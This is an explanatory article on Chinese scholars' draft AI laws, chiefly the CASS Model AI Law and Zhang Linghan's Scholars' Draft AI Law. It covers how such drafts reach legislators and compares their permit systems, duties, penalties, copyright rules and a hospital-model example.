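# Chinese scholars' draft AI laws and their influence on legislation

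## What a scholars' draft law is and how it reaches Chinese legislators

China regulates particular uses of artificial intelligence (AI), such as recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots, in some detail, but it has no single statute for AI as a whole. On 3 November 2026 an official of the state planning agency promised to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Several groups of legal scholars had already begun drafting complete AI laws, article by article, in 2023 and have offered them to the legislature. The two best known are the Model AI Law, from a team under Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), and the Scholars' Draft AI Law, from Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law and six colleagues.

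A scholars' draft is a complete bill that academics write and publish as a suggestion to lawmakers. It has chapters and numbered articles like a statute, but it has no legal force, and no state body has to answer it. The Chinese titles usually include the words "expert suggestion draft" or "scholars' suggestion draft". Webster and Zhou, in *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law*, a forum on Stanford University's DigiChina website, write that the government usually announces that it will draft a law, and then one or more groups of scholars write their own versions. Some of these versions contribute directly to legislative work and visibly influence the official text. In other cases, the whole effort stalls.

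The state-run Global Times, covering the launch of the Scholars' Draft AI Law, wrote that scholars provide two or three versions before an important law passes. The statement follows remarks by Zhang but is unattributed, so it may be Zhang's view or the reporter's own. It describes how often scholars write such drafts and doesn't show how often lawmakers use them. AI now has three. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) reported that four institutes, most of them at Zhejiang University, published version 1.0 of another expert draft in October 2026.

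Foreign readers can easily mistake a scholars' draft for an official one. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University introduced its English version of Zhang's text, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, as "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law". Readers can tell that no government office wrote it only from the bracketed words after the title, "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars". An official draft for public comment, by contrast, is a bill already before the legislature, and the comments go to the people who will revise it.

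Companies must obey a ministry's regulation, unlike a scholars' draft. Seven government departments jointly issued the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, for example, without a vote in the legislature, and the measures rank below a statute. A lawyer interviewed in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (钟, 2026) explained that in copyright disputes, judges can cite the measures when they reason about a company's duty of care, but cannot base a finding of infringement directly on them. A policy paper gives analysis and recommendations without statutory wording. Like a policy paper, a scholars' draft has no legal authority, but its drafters have had to decide who owes which duty to whom and what happens to those who fail in it.

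### How China makes a national law

The procedure is laid out in the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), which dates from 2000 and has had two rounds of amendment. The National People's Congress (NPC) is the national legislature. Its full annual session lasts only about ten days, so its permanent body, the NPC Standing Committee, passes most national laws between sessions, as Zhou explains in *How does a bill become law during the NPC?*

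A law normally begins as an entry in a legislative plan, a published list of laws the State Council (the cabinet) or the NPC Standing Committee intends to work on. The Council of Chairpersons, the Standing Committee's leadership group, approves the legislature's annual list, according to NPC Observer's *National People’s Congress and Its Standing Committee*. The Standing Committee can list a law without committing to a date for deliberating it. In its 2026 plan, it told "the relevant parties" to research and draft legislation on the healthy development of AI, and said the timing of any deliberation would depend on circumstances, according to the text in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026).

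The next step is drafting, which a ministry often does, though one of the NPC's special committees or the Legislative Affairs Commission, the Standing Committee's legal staff, can also take the lead. The commission is important but gets little attention abroad. It employs more lawyers and legal scholars than any other part of the NPC, and its full-time staff is larger than the Standing Committee itself, according to NPC Observer's *The Legislative Affairs Commission of China’s National Legislature and Its “Invisible Legislators”* (2018). The staff work mostly out of public view, and their decisions influence legislation from agenda-setting through deliberation.

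When a ministry drafts a law, the Ministry of Justice reviews the draft, and the State Council approves it and sends it to the legislature as a bill. China Justice Observer's *How Are Laws Made in China?* lists other bodies that can introduce bills: the supreme court, the supreme procuratorate (the national prosecution service), the Central Military Commission and the NPC's special committees. Thirty or more deputies may also jointly propose a bill to the full NPC.

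The Standing Committee then reads the bill, normally three times, according to South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong national security law*. Two readings are enough if the parties largely agree, and one in an emergency or for a very narrow bill that already has basic agreement, according to NPC Observer. The law against cross-border corruption took two sessions. Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports its first reading on 25 August 2026, and Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports its adoption at the next session, on 6 November. Disputed bills take far longer. China Daily's *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation* (2026) counts six deliberations for the administrative compulsion law and five for the securities law. If serious disagreement suspends a bill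 for two years, the Council of Chairpersons may end its deliberation.

The Standing Committee generally posts the draft online between readings, usually for at least thirty days, and anyone may comment. The law then passes by majority vote, and the president promulgates it.

Outsiders can try to influence a law at several points. Before a legislative plan comes out, they can press for the law to be included. While a ministry or committee is drafting, it can commission a text from them or ask for their advice. During the readings, committees can consult experts, and anyone can submit comments during the comment period. A finished scholars' draft is probably most useful in the early stages, before officials have settled on a structure of their own. AI legislation is still at that stage, since the government had published no bill by early November 2026.

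### The two teams

The Model AI Law came first among the scholars' drafts. The State Council announced in mid-2023 that it would prepare an AI law, and Zhou Hui's team released version 1.0 of the Model AI Law that August. Zhou was deputy director of the office for cyber and information law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a research academy that answers directly to the State Council. According to the title page of DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), the text came out of a CASS research project on the ethics review of AI. In an accompanying explanation, the drafters offered it as a reference for legislative work and announced that version 2.0 would follow.

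Zhang's group presented the Scholars' Draft AI Law in Beijing on 16 March 2024, a few days after the European Parliament had voted for the EU's AI Act. Global Times counted seven "universities and research institutions" behind the text. *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024), a notice by the law firm Akin Gump, credits seven law schools, which is slightly inaccurate because one of the drafters, Cheng Ying, is a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The other members include Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, who is listed right after Zhang in Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*.

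The two teams are not really rivals. In 2024 a journal of Beihang University in Beijing published a roundtable in *人工智能法* (杨, 张 and colleagues, 2024), with contributions from Zhou Hui, Zhang, Yang and Cheng. The editors observed that most academics by then favoured faster legislation but still disagreed about the law's aims, structure and specific rules.

### The routes to legislators

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, gives the best general account of how academic ideas get into Chinese AI rules. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) traces the provisions of finished regulations back to their origins. It describes a "policy funnel" of four layers: events in the world that create a problem, the ideology of Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, a "world of ideas" in which scholars, journalists and companies argue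 over solutions, and the ministries that write the rules. Ideas move back and forth between the layers. Sheehan concluded that provisions often go back to think tanks or academics. This is encouraging for scholars who draft laws, but his evidence comes from regulations, mostly issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. A statute must also get past the State Council and the NPC, neither of which took part in those regulations.

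The most direct route is a government commission. For example, a government office asked a team at CASS, led by Zhou Hanhua (a different scholar from Zhou Hui), to work on personal information protection, and the team produced a draft law in 2005. As concern about deepfakes grew between 2017 and 2020, AI regulators similarly asked policy analysts and technical organisations close to government to explore possible rules, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024). Neither of the two AI drafts is known to have come from a government commission. An academy project produced one, and the scholars who wrote the other presented it to the public and the legislature on their own initiative.

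Advisory roles are harder to judge, because the people who report them tend to be friendly to the scholars. Global Times wrote that every member of Zhang's group had taken part in legislation, but did not say which laws or when. The newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author calls Zhang a close friend, introduced an article of hers by saying she had "actively contributed to China's AI regulatory consultations". Zhang's seat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI is a matter of record, but that body has no part in Chinese lawmaking. Sheehan, who has less reason to praise Zhang, counts her among the notable scholars in China's AI debates.

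CAICT has better-documented ties to regulators. Sheehan singles it out as particularly influential among think tanks and reports that its experts have worked closely with the CAC on AI governance. When the CAC writes a regulation, it often draws on specialists from institutes under other ministries. So at least one of the seven drafters works at an institute that regulators regularly consult, though nothing published shows whether Cheng ever brought the draft to them.

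Some academics hold office in the legislature and may disagree with the drafters. Zhou Guangquan is dean of Tsinghua University's law school and vice-chair of the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee, which plays a central role in reviewing bills. At a Beijing forum in spring 2025, Zhou said he saw no urgent need for a comprehensive AI law, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025).

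Forums like that one are a separate route, since officials and professors speak at the same event. Beijing Normal University's *Build a Clean Cyberspace with Good Laws* (2025) describes another, which two bureaus of the CAC organised with a law school in June 2025. Such events make contact easy, but we can't tell from them whether anyone discussed a particular draft, and the June forum was about online civility and the rule of law in general.

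Scholars can publish proposals without being invited. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?*, which appeared in a journal of Yang's university, Zhang (张 2024) argued that the law should aim to promote development and lay down general provisions, with the regulatory system completed in steps. Chinese academics also circulate drafts and commentary on the messaging platform WeChat, where officials can read them. The press carries competing advice. In the Legal Daily interview of July 2026, Zhi Zhenfeng defended making rules field by field first and passing a unified law once conditions are ripe. Zhi, like Zhou Hui, works at the CASS law institute, which produced the Model AI Law, so officials who want to wait can find academic support there too.

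The remaining route is through deputies to the NPC, who can ask for a law publicly and on the record. This route has worked in other fields. 朱 and 马 (2025) profiled Bamo Qubumo, a CASS researcher who sits on the Standing Committee. Bamo's 2023 proposal to revise the law on intangible cultural heritage later entered the legislature's five-year plan. Bamo had the advantage of holding a seat as well as an academic post. In the same year, one NPC committee dealt with 37 bills from deputies, according to the National People's Congress' *2023 Special Committee Year end Reports* (2024). Seventeen of them asked for a law on public-interest litigation by prosecutors. The committee took charge of the drafting, and the Standing Committee adopted the law in November 2026. But 32 of the 37 bills concerned projects that were already in a legislative plan by the time the committee reported, so a deputy's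 request often adds weight to work already under way.

Deputies to the National People's Congress (NPC) have been asking for AI regulation for some time. Cao (2025), in *Guardrails needed for AI growth*, reported calls for it from deputies and political advisers at the annual session in March 2025. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* noted that Legal Daily ran a front-page story on 17 June 2025 under a headline about multiple NPC deputies proposing an AI law. Individual deputies had made the request, but two English-language accounts overstated it. Digital Policy Alert's *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025) logged it as a motion that the Standing Committee had announced, and Werner (2025), in *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law*, described the legislature itself as the proposer.

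Werner's summary, on the blog of an AI auditing company, is the fullest of these English accounts, and it doesn't mention any deputy working from a scholars' text. It reports that the deputies wanted four categories of AI: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency risks, and low-risk systems. Version 1.0 of the Model AI Law instead sorts AI by whether a developer needs a permit, and has no list of prohibited applications, as the lawyer Hunter Dorwart remarked in the DigiChina forum. Cheng, for the other team, told Global Times that their draft reserves its regulation for critical AI, and contrasted this with the four risk levels of the EU's AI Act. The deputies' scheme is closest to the European one, which Zhou Guangquan had been reluctant to draw on at the forum that spring. They may still have borrowed from the scholars on other points, such as support for industry,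 where most Chinese proposals sound alike.

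## Permits for listed AI: the CASS Model AI Law

Version 1.0 of the Model AI Law sorts AI products and services with a negative list. Companies need a government permit for anything on the list. For anything else, they only need to file some information with the regulator. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), arranged by Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China, provides all 73 articles in English. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the translators chose between the two according to context, so the choice in a particular article isn't worth reading much into.

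### How the list works

Under Article 23, a new regulator, the National AI Office, draws up the list and updates it periodically. The Office must consider how important a kind of AI is to economic and social development, and how badly national security, the public interest, the economic order or people's legal rights would suffer if somebody attacked, altered or destroyed the AI, or obtained or used it illegally. The second factor mostly covers sabotage, theft and misuse. It applies less well to a medical model that gives dangerous advice through its own errors, though the Office could probably still list such a model because of its importance.

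Article 24 requires a company to get a permit before offering listed AI and before starting research and development on it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), a paper on regulating advanced models, mentions only permission before deployment and omits the stricter requirement. According to Jason Zhou of Concordia AI in DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), the drafters' accompanying explanation presented the list as a way to balance safety and development, with safety as the bottom line. That doesn't explain why control has to begin so early. The criteria in Article 23 suggest a reason: a thief can take a dangerous model from the laboratory that trained it, and a permit required only at release would not address that risk. An early permit is hard to apply to general-purpose models, however, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it and so may not know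 at the start whether it belongs on the list.

A company with a permit may develop and sell AI on the negative list. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the forum, described the list as one of AI firms and services that are off-limits, but that description fits only a separate list in Article 59, which the draft also calls "a Negative List". Under that article, the Office can list foreign organisations or individuals whose AI activities harm Chinese citizens' rights, national security or the public interest, and can then restrict or ban their AI work in China.

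### One application from start to finish

The draft names no listed products, but if the Office listed AI that controls electricity grids, a company that wanted to build such a model would first have to meet the conditions in Article 25. It must be a legal person established in China, and the person in charge must be a Chinese citizen. It needs dedicated staff who understand quality control, safety, human supervision and compliance. It also needs working systems for quality management, data security and ethics review, as well as technical safeguards that keep the AI safe and controllable. It must have adequate premises, equipment and money, and an emergency plan suited to the risks.

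A foreign firm could presumably apply through a Chinese subsidiary headed by a Chinese citizen, but not from abroad. For unlisted AI, Article 41 only requires a foreign company to set up an office or name a representative in China.

The company then applies under Article 26, which requires proof that it meets the conditions, details of how it has put its management systems into practice, and a safety assessment report on the AI. The report is an awkward requirement at this stage because the grid model doesn't exist yet, so the company can assess only its plans. The Model AI Law requires the same documents from companies that want to start training and companies that want to sell a finished product.

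Article 27 gives the Office 10 working days for a preliminary review, in which it checks the papers and can ask for corrections. If the company doesn't supply them and has no good reason, the Office treats the application as withdrawn. If the papers are complete, the Office must decide within 45 days, which its head can extend by 10 days. In the Chinese text, the preliminary review and the 45 days both start when the Office accepts the application, so a company with complete papers should have an answer within 55 days. If the Office refuses, it must give its reasons in writing.

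A permit covers a fixed period and a defined scope. Under Article 29, the holder must apply again if it goes beyond that scope, or if technical improvements, new uses or new groups of users change the risks. If our company wanted to adapt its grid model to run a water network, for example, it would probably need a new permit. The draft doesn't define how large a change in risk has to be, so this rule could be a heavy burden for a developer that improves its model every few months. A permit holder may apply for renewal six months before the permit expires, and has three months to apply for cancellation if it abandons the work.

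The company must display its permit number prominently on the product (Article 30). Anyone may report unlawful work on listed AI to the Office, which must look into the report promptly (Article 31). People who have doubts about a listed system may also ask the Office for an explanation, and it must respond (Article 32).

Under Article 28, the Office may suspend a company's permit and set a deadline for correcting the problems if the company has broken the law and there has been a major safety incident, a series of incidents or a series of administrative penalties. The Office may revoke the permit only if the company misses the deadline, or if another incident or penalty follows the suspension.

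Under Article 63, a company that goes ahead without a permit faces an order to stop and a fine of up to 4% of its previous year's revenue. But the article mistakenly cites violations of Article 32, which covers explanations, instead of Article 24, which bans work without a permit. The Chinese original has the same error. The fine also has no fixed minimum or alternative amount, so a start-up with no revenue could train a listed model without a permit and owe no fine, although the Office could still order it to stop.

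A company that sells an unlisted product, such as an app that sorts holiday photographs, can launch it without prior approval. Within 10 working days of the launch, the company must file its name and contact details, the app's area of use and types of algorithm, a safety assessment that it has carried out itself, and the information it proposes to make public (Article 44). If the papers are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to issue a filing number. A developer that offers nothing to customers does not have to file. A company that files false information loses its filing and, in serious cases, is fined between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan.

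### Duties that don't depend on a permit

Article 4 sets out a general principle that humans must always be able to supervise and control AI. Article 50 adds a specific duty only for providers of listed AI, who must ensure that a person can step in or take over at any time while the system is running on its own. For the grid model, an operator must be able to switch to manual control. The photo app's developer has only the general principle to follow.

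The duties on testing and incident response, by contrast, apply to all developers and providers. Article 33 requires them to test their AI for security before they use it or put it on the market, keep it running safely for its whole life, and keep records good enough to trace the cause of an accident. Under Article 34, a developer that discovers an incident must act at once and notify the companies that provide the AI to users. The provider must also act, tell its users, and report to the regulator on how the incident happened, how far it has spread and what it has done about it. The provider need not tell its users if it can effectively prevent actual harm to them, but the regulator can require it to.

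Article 34 requires the developer to assess any incident a provider reports, since several companies may have built products on the same model. If the fault started in development, the developer must warn the other providers and suspend or withdraw the AI until the problem is solved. The article sets no deadline in hours or days for these steps.

Qiheng Chen, writing for DigiChina, considered this division of labour an improvement on the government's 2023 measures on generative AI, which put model developers and companies selling products to the public in one category. Chen also thought the duty to help providers would stop developers from escaping responsibility through contract terms or by citing business secrets.

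Article 43 deals specifically with foundation models, which are trained on large amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks. Their developers must have systems for managing risks, models and data. They must set rules for the companies that build on the model, and stop serving any company that seriously breaks the law. They must also publish a social responsibility report every year and set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise the model's development. These duties apply whether or not the model is on the negative list.

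Article 43 doesn't give the outside body the power to see particular documents, halt a training run or report to the Office, and it doesn't say who appoints the members. The draft also doesn't define a foundation model or set a size threshold, so a small university team might have to set up the same kind of body as a large company.

Jason Zhou saw the provisions on foundation models and human control as further evidence that Chinese and international experts increasingly agreed about the risks of the most advanced AI. The provisions on human control support this fairly well. Article 43 is weaker evidence because it names threats to national security, the public interest, individual rights and economic order, and the drafters used almost the same words for the negative list as a whole.

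Article 61 sets the general penalties. The regulator starts with a warning and an order to correct the violation, and it can confiscate illegal income and stop the service. A company that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases the maximum is 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue, and responsible managers can be fined up to 1 million yuan. Article 69 exempts a company from administrative punishment if an evaluation finds its compliance programme effective.

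Article 61 also has a numbering error. Its fines apply to violations of Articles 34 to 51, but the companies' duties run from Article 33 to Article 50, and Article 51 is about the regulator. The drafters probably meant 33 to 50. As written, a company that skipped the security tests in Article 33 wouldn't face these fines. Mistakes like this are easy to correct, but lawmakers could hardly copy the chapter on penalties as it stands.

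Victims can also sue. Article 66 requires developers and providers that have neglected their duties to pay for the damage their AI causes to personal rights and interests, unless they can prove they were not at fault.

### Three revisions and the objections to the draft

The team has revised its text three times. Version 1.1 came out on 7 September 2023, about three weeks after the original. Akin's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), a short notice, mentions safety issues and the distribution of responsibilities but does not list individual changes.

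The team presented version 2.0 on 16 April 2024 at a conference that CASS hosted with the Internet Society of China and several universities, according to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024). The drafters now came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, lists 30 drafters and gives 28 June 2025 as the date of issue.

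The revisions have kept the negative list. Version 1.0 already separated permits from filing, though Akin's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) presented the clear separation as a feature of version 2.0, meant to spare the industry excessive compliance costs.

The experts who commented in 2023 worried mainly about what would go on the list. Mingli Shi wrote for DigiChina that a long, broad or vague list could still hold back technology, and that the draft lacked details or criteria. Article 23 does contain criteria, but they are so general that two regulators could apply them honestly and produce very different lists. Jason Zhou pointed out that the draft didn't explain how the list would relate to the ethics reviews run by the Ministry of Science and Technology, so a company might have to satisfy two authorities about the same project.

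Article 73 helps companies a little by requiring the Office to publish the list at least six months before the law takes effect. But legislators would presumably have to pass the law without seeing the list. Leaving the contents to a regulator has an advantage in a field that changes so fast, and the drafters seem to have kept to that choice, since neither Zhou and colleagues' summary of version 3.0 nor the one in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) names any product for the list.

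The commentators also doubted whether the National AI Office would bring order. The drafters wanted to avoid what Chinese writers call "nine dragons governing the water", in which many agencies claim authority over the same thing. Article 12 makes the Office responsible for the development and management of AI, so the body that decides on permits would also promote the industry. The Office's powers under Article 51 include setting standards, monitoring risks, responding to emergencies and investigating violations.

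Shi cited privacy regulation as a warning. The Personal Information Protection Law gave the CAC, the internet regulator, a coordinating role, but supervision remained divided among the CAC, the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police ministry and others. Shi concluded that a new office would need explicit powers to investigate, regulate and enforce, and that the law would have to limit the authority of existing agencies. Version 1.0 largely gives the office those powers, but it doesn't limit the other agencies' authority, since Article 12 only requires other departments to cooperate according to their respective responsibilities. Chen added that defining the new office's remit would first require deciding which harms from AI existing laws cannot deal with.

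The revisions only partly address this. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* that version 2.0 added a committee of experts on AI ethics and specific duties for state bodies. The duties make the draft stricter on the state, because version 1.0 mostly treated government agencies as customers to encourage. The committee is only advisory, so it takes no power away from any ministry. Wang and colleagues defend a central authority as a way to avoid fragmented regulation, but don't address Shi's example of the privacy law. Theirs is an insider's account, since at least four of the five helped draft version 3.0.

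Later versions respond more fully to Chen's objection about open-source models, which developers release for others to use and modify. Chen had objected that version 1.0 didn't treat these models separately, even though researchers who publish them may lack the money for continuing compliance work. Chen also valued open models as competition for dominant companies that keep their best systems private. Article 16 of version 1.0 encouraged open-source platforms and communities but didn't reduce anyone's duties. Global Times reported that version 2.0 proposed open-source communities with guidelines for companies. Version 3.0 offers incentives for open-source work.

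In April 2025, MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* described an updated academic proposal, probably version 3.0 or a text close to it, that would clarify when developers may use copyrighted material to train open-source foundation models. Such measures, including tax breaks, make open-source work cheaper and legally safer, but they do not exempt a researcher who wants to publish a listed model from the permit procedure.

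Other changes also favour industry. Version 2.0 introduced tax benefits for companies that invest in safety, and version 3.0 has tax incentives and third-party evaluation to help small and medium-sized firms. Version 3.0 also contains a "safe harbour" that limits the liability of generative AI providers under certain conditions. Zhou and colleagues present this rule as new, while MLex described it as strengthening an existing one. According to MLex, it concerns liability for infringement, so it loosens the rules on compensation but does not change the permit system.

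Version 3.0 also provides for ethics review throughout an AI system's life, whereas version 1.0 only referred developers to existing national rules. It includes rights for users and would have officials check whether new and existing laws still suit the technology and its risks. The most important addition for safety may be protection for whistleblowers. Version 1.0 let anyone report illegal work on listed AI but didn't protect employees who did so, and employees are the most likely to know that a company is training a model without a permit.

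How much advance approval companies should need is still disputed. Hunter Dorwart warned in 2023 that the filings and security assessments in the Model AI Law could overlap with those already required under other rules. In 2026, businesses were still complaining about duplicate compliance work and too many procedures before launch. Scholars told Caixin in October 2026 that the rival draft from Zhejiang University offered remedies for both.

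## Extra duties for critical AI: the Scholars' Draft AI Law

The Scholars' Draft AI Law, written by Zhang, Yang and five colleagues, places extra duties on companies that develop or provide a group of important systems it calls critical AI. It has no negative list and creates no permit of its own. Under Article 49, a company needs a licence only where another law or regulation requires one.

### Which systems are critical

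Article 50 covers AI used in critical information infrastructure, such as the computer systems behind a power grid, and AI that significantly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity. It also covers foundation models above certain levels of computing power, number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) and scale of use. Other laws and regulations can add other kinds of AI. The article gives no figures for these levels and leaves unclear whether a model must exceed all three. If it must, a new model couldn't qualify this way until many people were using it.

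Under Article 62, "the State" identifies critical AI and announces the results, but the article names no specific body. Ministries and their local counterparts would presumably do the work, since Article 59 divides supervision among existing departments and Article 61 has them write and update the standards for grading AI. A coordinating mechanism would set common rules (Article 58), but the draft does not create a National AI Office.

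Under the Scholars' Draft AI Law, the departments grade AI by its economic and social importance and by the harm it may cause. Unlike in the Model AI Law, the harm need not come from an attack or misuse, so regulators could consider a medical model's own errors.

At the 2024 Beihang roundtable, Zhang defended the critical AI category mainly because it would mean lighter duties for developers of ordinary AI. Cheng Ying argued that uniform regulation could slow down Chinese companies that were still catching up.

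Article 95 excludes personal and family use, scientific research, and free and open-source AI from the entire law. Han Xuzhi, another drafter, explained at the roundtable that university laboratories would otherwise have to carry out risk assessments, and that people who publish open-source models can hardly control what others do with them. Han would regulate development once the product is meant for third parties or the public.

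The open-source exclusion has no upper limit on capability. A company could publish a very powerful model free of charge and have none of the duties for critical AI, even though anyone could then modify the model and remove its safeguards. The law would still apply to companies that sold products built on the model.

### What companies must do for critical AI

Articles 51 to 57 contain the extra duties. A company must plan, build and run its security measures alongside the AI. It needs a security management department and a named person in charge, whose contact details it must publish. Developers who label training data must write rules for the labelling and audit the results. At least once a year the company must assess the AI's risks, or hire someone else to do so, fix any problems and report to the regulator.

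When the company finds a risk, it must tell users, and it must give them practical means of supervising the AI (Article 55). It must also have an emergency plan and report incidents promptly (Article 56). A company that merges, splits up or dissolves must notify the regulator and deal with the AI as instructed, presumably so that no critical system is left without an owner.

A provider registers only after the regulator notifies it that its AI is critical. It then has 7 working days to register on a national platform, and the regulator has 30 working days to record the registration or ask for more documents (Article 53). The article gives the regulator no power to refuse a registration. The main outside check comes later, through the random inspections and tests in Article 62.

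### Safety rules for all AI

Article 9 requires all developers and providers to assess and explain safety risks and to set up human supervision and audit. It is a general principle and doesn't specify how often people must check the AI or whether they must be able to stop it.

Under Article 35, people and organisations whose interests AI may significantly affect can ask the provider for an explanation, reject a decision made solely by AI, and ask the provider to decide again with human participation. For example, if an online lender's AI turned down a loan, the applicant could ask for a person to reconsider it. The right would be little help if an employee had already approved the refusal without much thought, because the AI would not have decided alone. A provider that rejects a request must give reasons, and the person who made it can sue (Article 40). Version 1.0 of the Model AI Law only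 lets users demand an explanation and complain if it is unreasonable.

Before offering a product, companies must assess possible bias, effects on the public and on individuals, whether an ethics review has taken place, and whether their safeguards match the risk (Article 42). They must repeat the assessment after significant changes and keep the report for three years, but they needn't send it to the regulator. They may consider cost when choosing safeguards (Article 41). They must deal with every incident immediately but need to report only major ones (Article 43).

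The draft also lets insurers help supervise companies. Insurance is voluntary, but under Article 44 an insurer may inspect a company's safety if the contract allows it, and may raise the premium or end the contract if the company neglects its duties.

Regulators can question people, copy records, inspect premises and, with the department head's approval, seize equipment (Article 65). A company that refuses to correct a violation faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases the maximum is 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, and regulators can bar the managers responsible from senior posts for a time (Article 82). Companies that have effective compliance systems and cooperate may have their penalties, including criminal ones, reduced or waived (Article 93).

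Yang, one of the drafters, argued at the roundtable that the law should prevent AI from giving people social scores or detecting their emotions at work and in education. The draft bans neither, and Article 76 allows AI-based social credit scoring as long as it doesn't infringe equal access to public services or other legitimate rights.

### "General AI" and two translation problems

Article 77 has separate rules for developers of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The term can mean general-purpose AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually refers to AI that can match humans at most intellectual work. Developers must make such systems safe and trustworthy through "value alignment and other technical means", make them more transparent and explainable, assess them regularly according to their risks and capabilities, and report the results to the regulator.

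Value alignment means getting an AI system to act in line with human values or intentions, so Article 77 addresses the risk that a broadly capable system will act against them. It doesn't mention people losing control of AI or using it to make weapons, and it doesn't specify whose values count or what a developer must do if a system fails an assessment. Article 17, which also concerns general AI, only provides for state support of basic research on it.

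CSET's translator preferred "general AI" because Article 94 defines the term as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in many fields, without comparing it to human thinking. But the translation still uses "AGI" in Articles 17 and 77. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), a copy in a database of AI policy documents, keeps "AGI" and omits the translator's explanation. English readers could easily conclude that Article 77 is about a future technology, although today's large chatbots probably fit the definition.

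The two English versions also translate *anquan* (safety or security) differently. In Article 4, the state assures "the safety of AI" in CSET's version and "the safety and security of AI" in AGORA's. CSET's translator, like those of the Model AI Law, chose the English word case by case, and some of the choices are misleading. The "security risk assessment" in Article 42 begins with bias and includes ethics review, which few English speakers would call security. At the roundtable, Yang cited a Chinese white paper that includes reliability, transparency, fairness and privacy in AI's *anquan*. On that reading, a dangerously wrong diagnosis could be a "security incident" even if nobody had hacked the system.

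### Training on copyrighted works

The drafters also wanted to promote the industry, and Article 24 may be their most valuable concession to it. A developer may train a model on copyrighted data without permission or payment if the use differs from the data's original purpose or function, doesn't interfere with its normal use and doesn't unreasonably harm the owner. The developer must mark the source conspicuously.

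Cheng said at the roundtable that such a rule was needed because Chinese developers trained their large models mostly on foreign open-source datasets, and copyright made it hard to collect commercial data or the contents of CNKI, a large Chinese database of academic papers.

CSET's introduction says the draft allows training on copyrighted material "in most cases", which may be too confident. A textbook publisher could argue that a model unreasonably harms textbook sales by answering students' questions, and a court would have to decide. Marking sources would also be difficult for a developer whose data came from millions of web pages.

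Version 1.0 of the Model AI Law included only a promise to explore suitable intellectual property rules. When Zhou Hui presented version 2.0 at the roundtable, he proposed combining fair use with statutory licensing. Under a statutory licence, a developer normally has to pay but doesn't need permission, so authors might earn more under Zhou's approach.

### A hospital model under both drafts

Suppose a Chinese company wants to train a large new foundation model and sell it to hospitals, where it will suggest diagnoses and treatments. The table compares the company's main duties under the Scholars' Draft AI Law with those under version 1.0 of the Model AI Law, using DigiChina's translation. Numbers in brackets refer to articles.

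| Stage | Model AI Law 1.0 | Scholars' Draft AI Law |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Get a permit if the model is on the negative list (24). Listed or not, set up risk management and a mainly external supervisory body (38, 43). | No permit under this law. Plan security measures together with the model (51). Check the quality of the training data and the conditions for using copyrighted works (24, 45). |
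| Before release | Test the model (33). If it is listed, hold a permit to provide it and ensure that a person can take over (24, 50). If it is unlisted, release it and file within 10 working days (44). | Assess the risks (42). Use value alignment and other means to make the model safe (77). Get any licence that other laws require (49, 72). Register within 7 working days of official notice that the model is critical, whenever that comes (53). |
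| After an accident | Act at once, inform the hospitals and report to the regulator. If the fault arose in development, warn other providers and suspend or withdraw the model until it is fixed (34). | Activate the emergency plan, take remedial measures and report promptly (56). Disclose the risk to users (55). The company may interrupt the model if necessary (56). |

The model would almost certainly be critical AI, because it affects patients' lives. If the National AI Office has put it on the negative list, the Model AI Law is far stricter than the Scholars' Draft AI Law, since the Office can stop the company before training starts. If the model isn't on the list, the Scholars' Draft AI Law would be stricter, because it requires yearly assessments and random inspections, while the Model AI Law requires an audit only every two years (Article 46). Version 2.0 of the Model AI Law is looser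 still for unlisted products. According to Zhou Hui, providers have to file only if they have more than a certain number of users, so the provider of a model sold to a few small hospitals might not have to file.

The Scholars' Draft AI Law would be easier for a foreign company to comply with. It does not require a Chinese citizen to be in charge, and the drafter Xu Xiaoben told Global Times that foreign firms would have no obligations beyond the existing rules on foreign investment.

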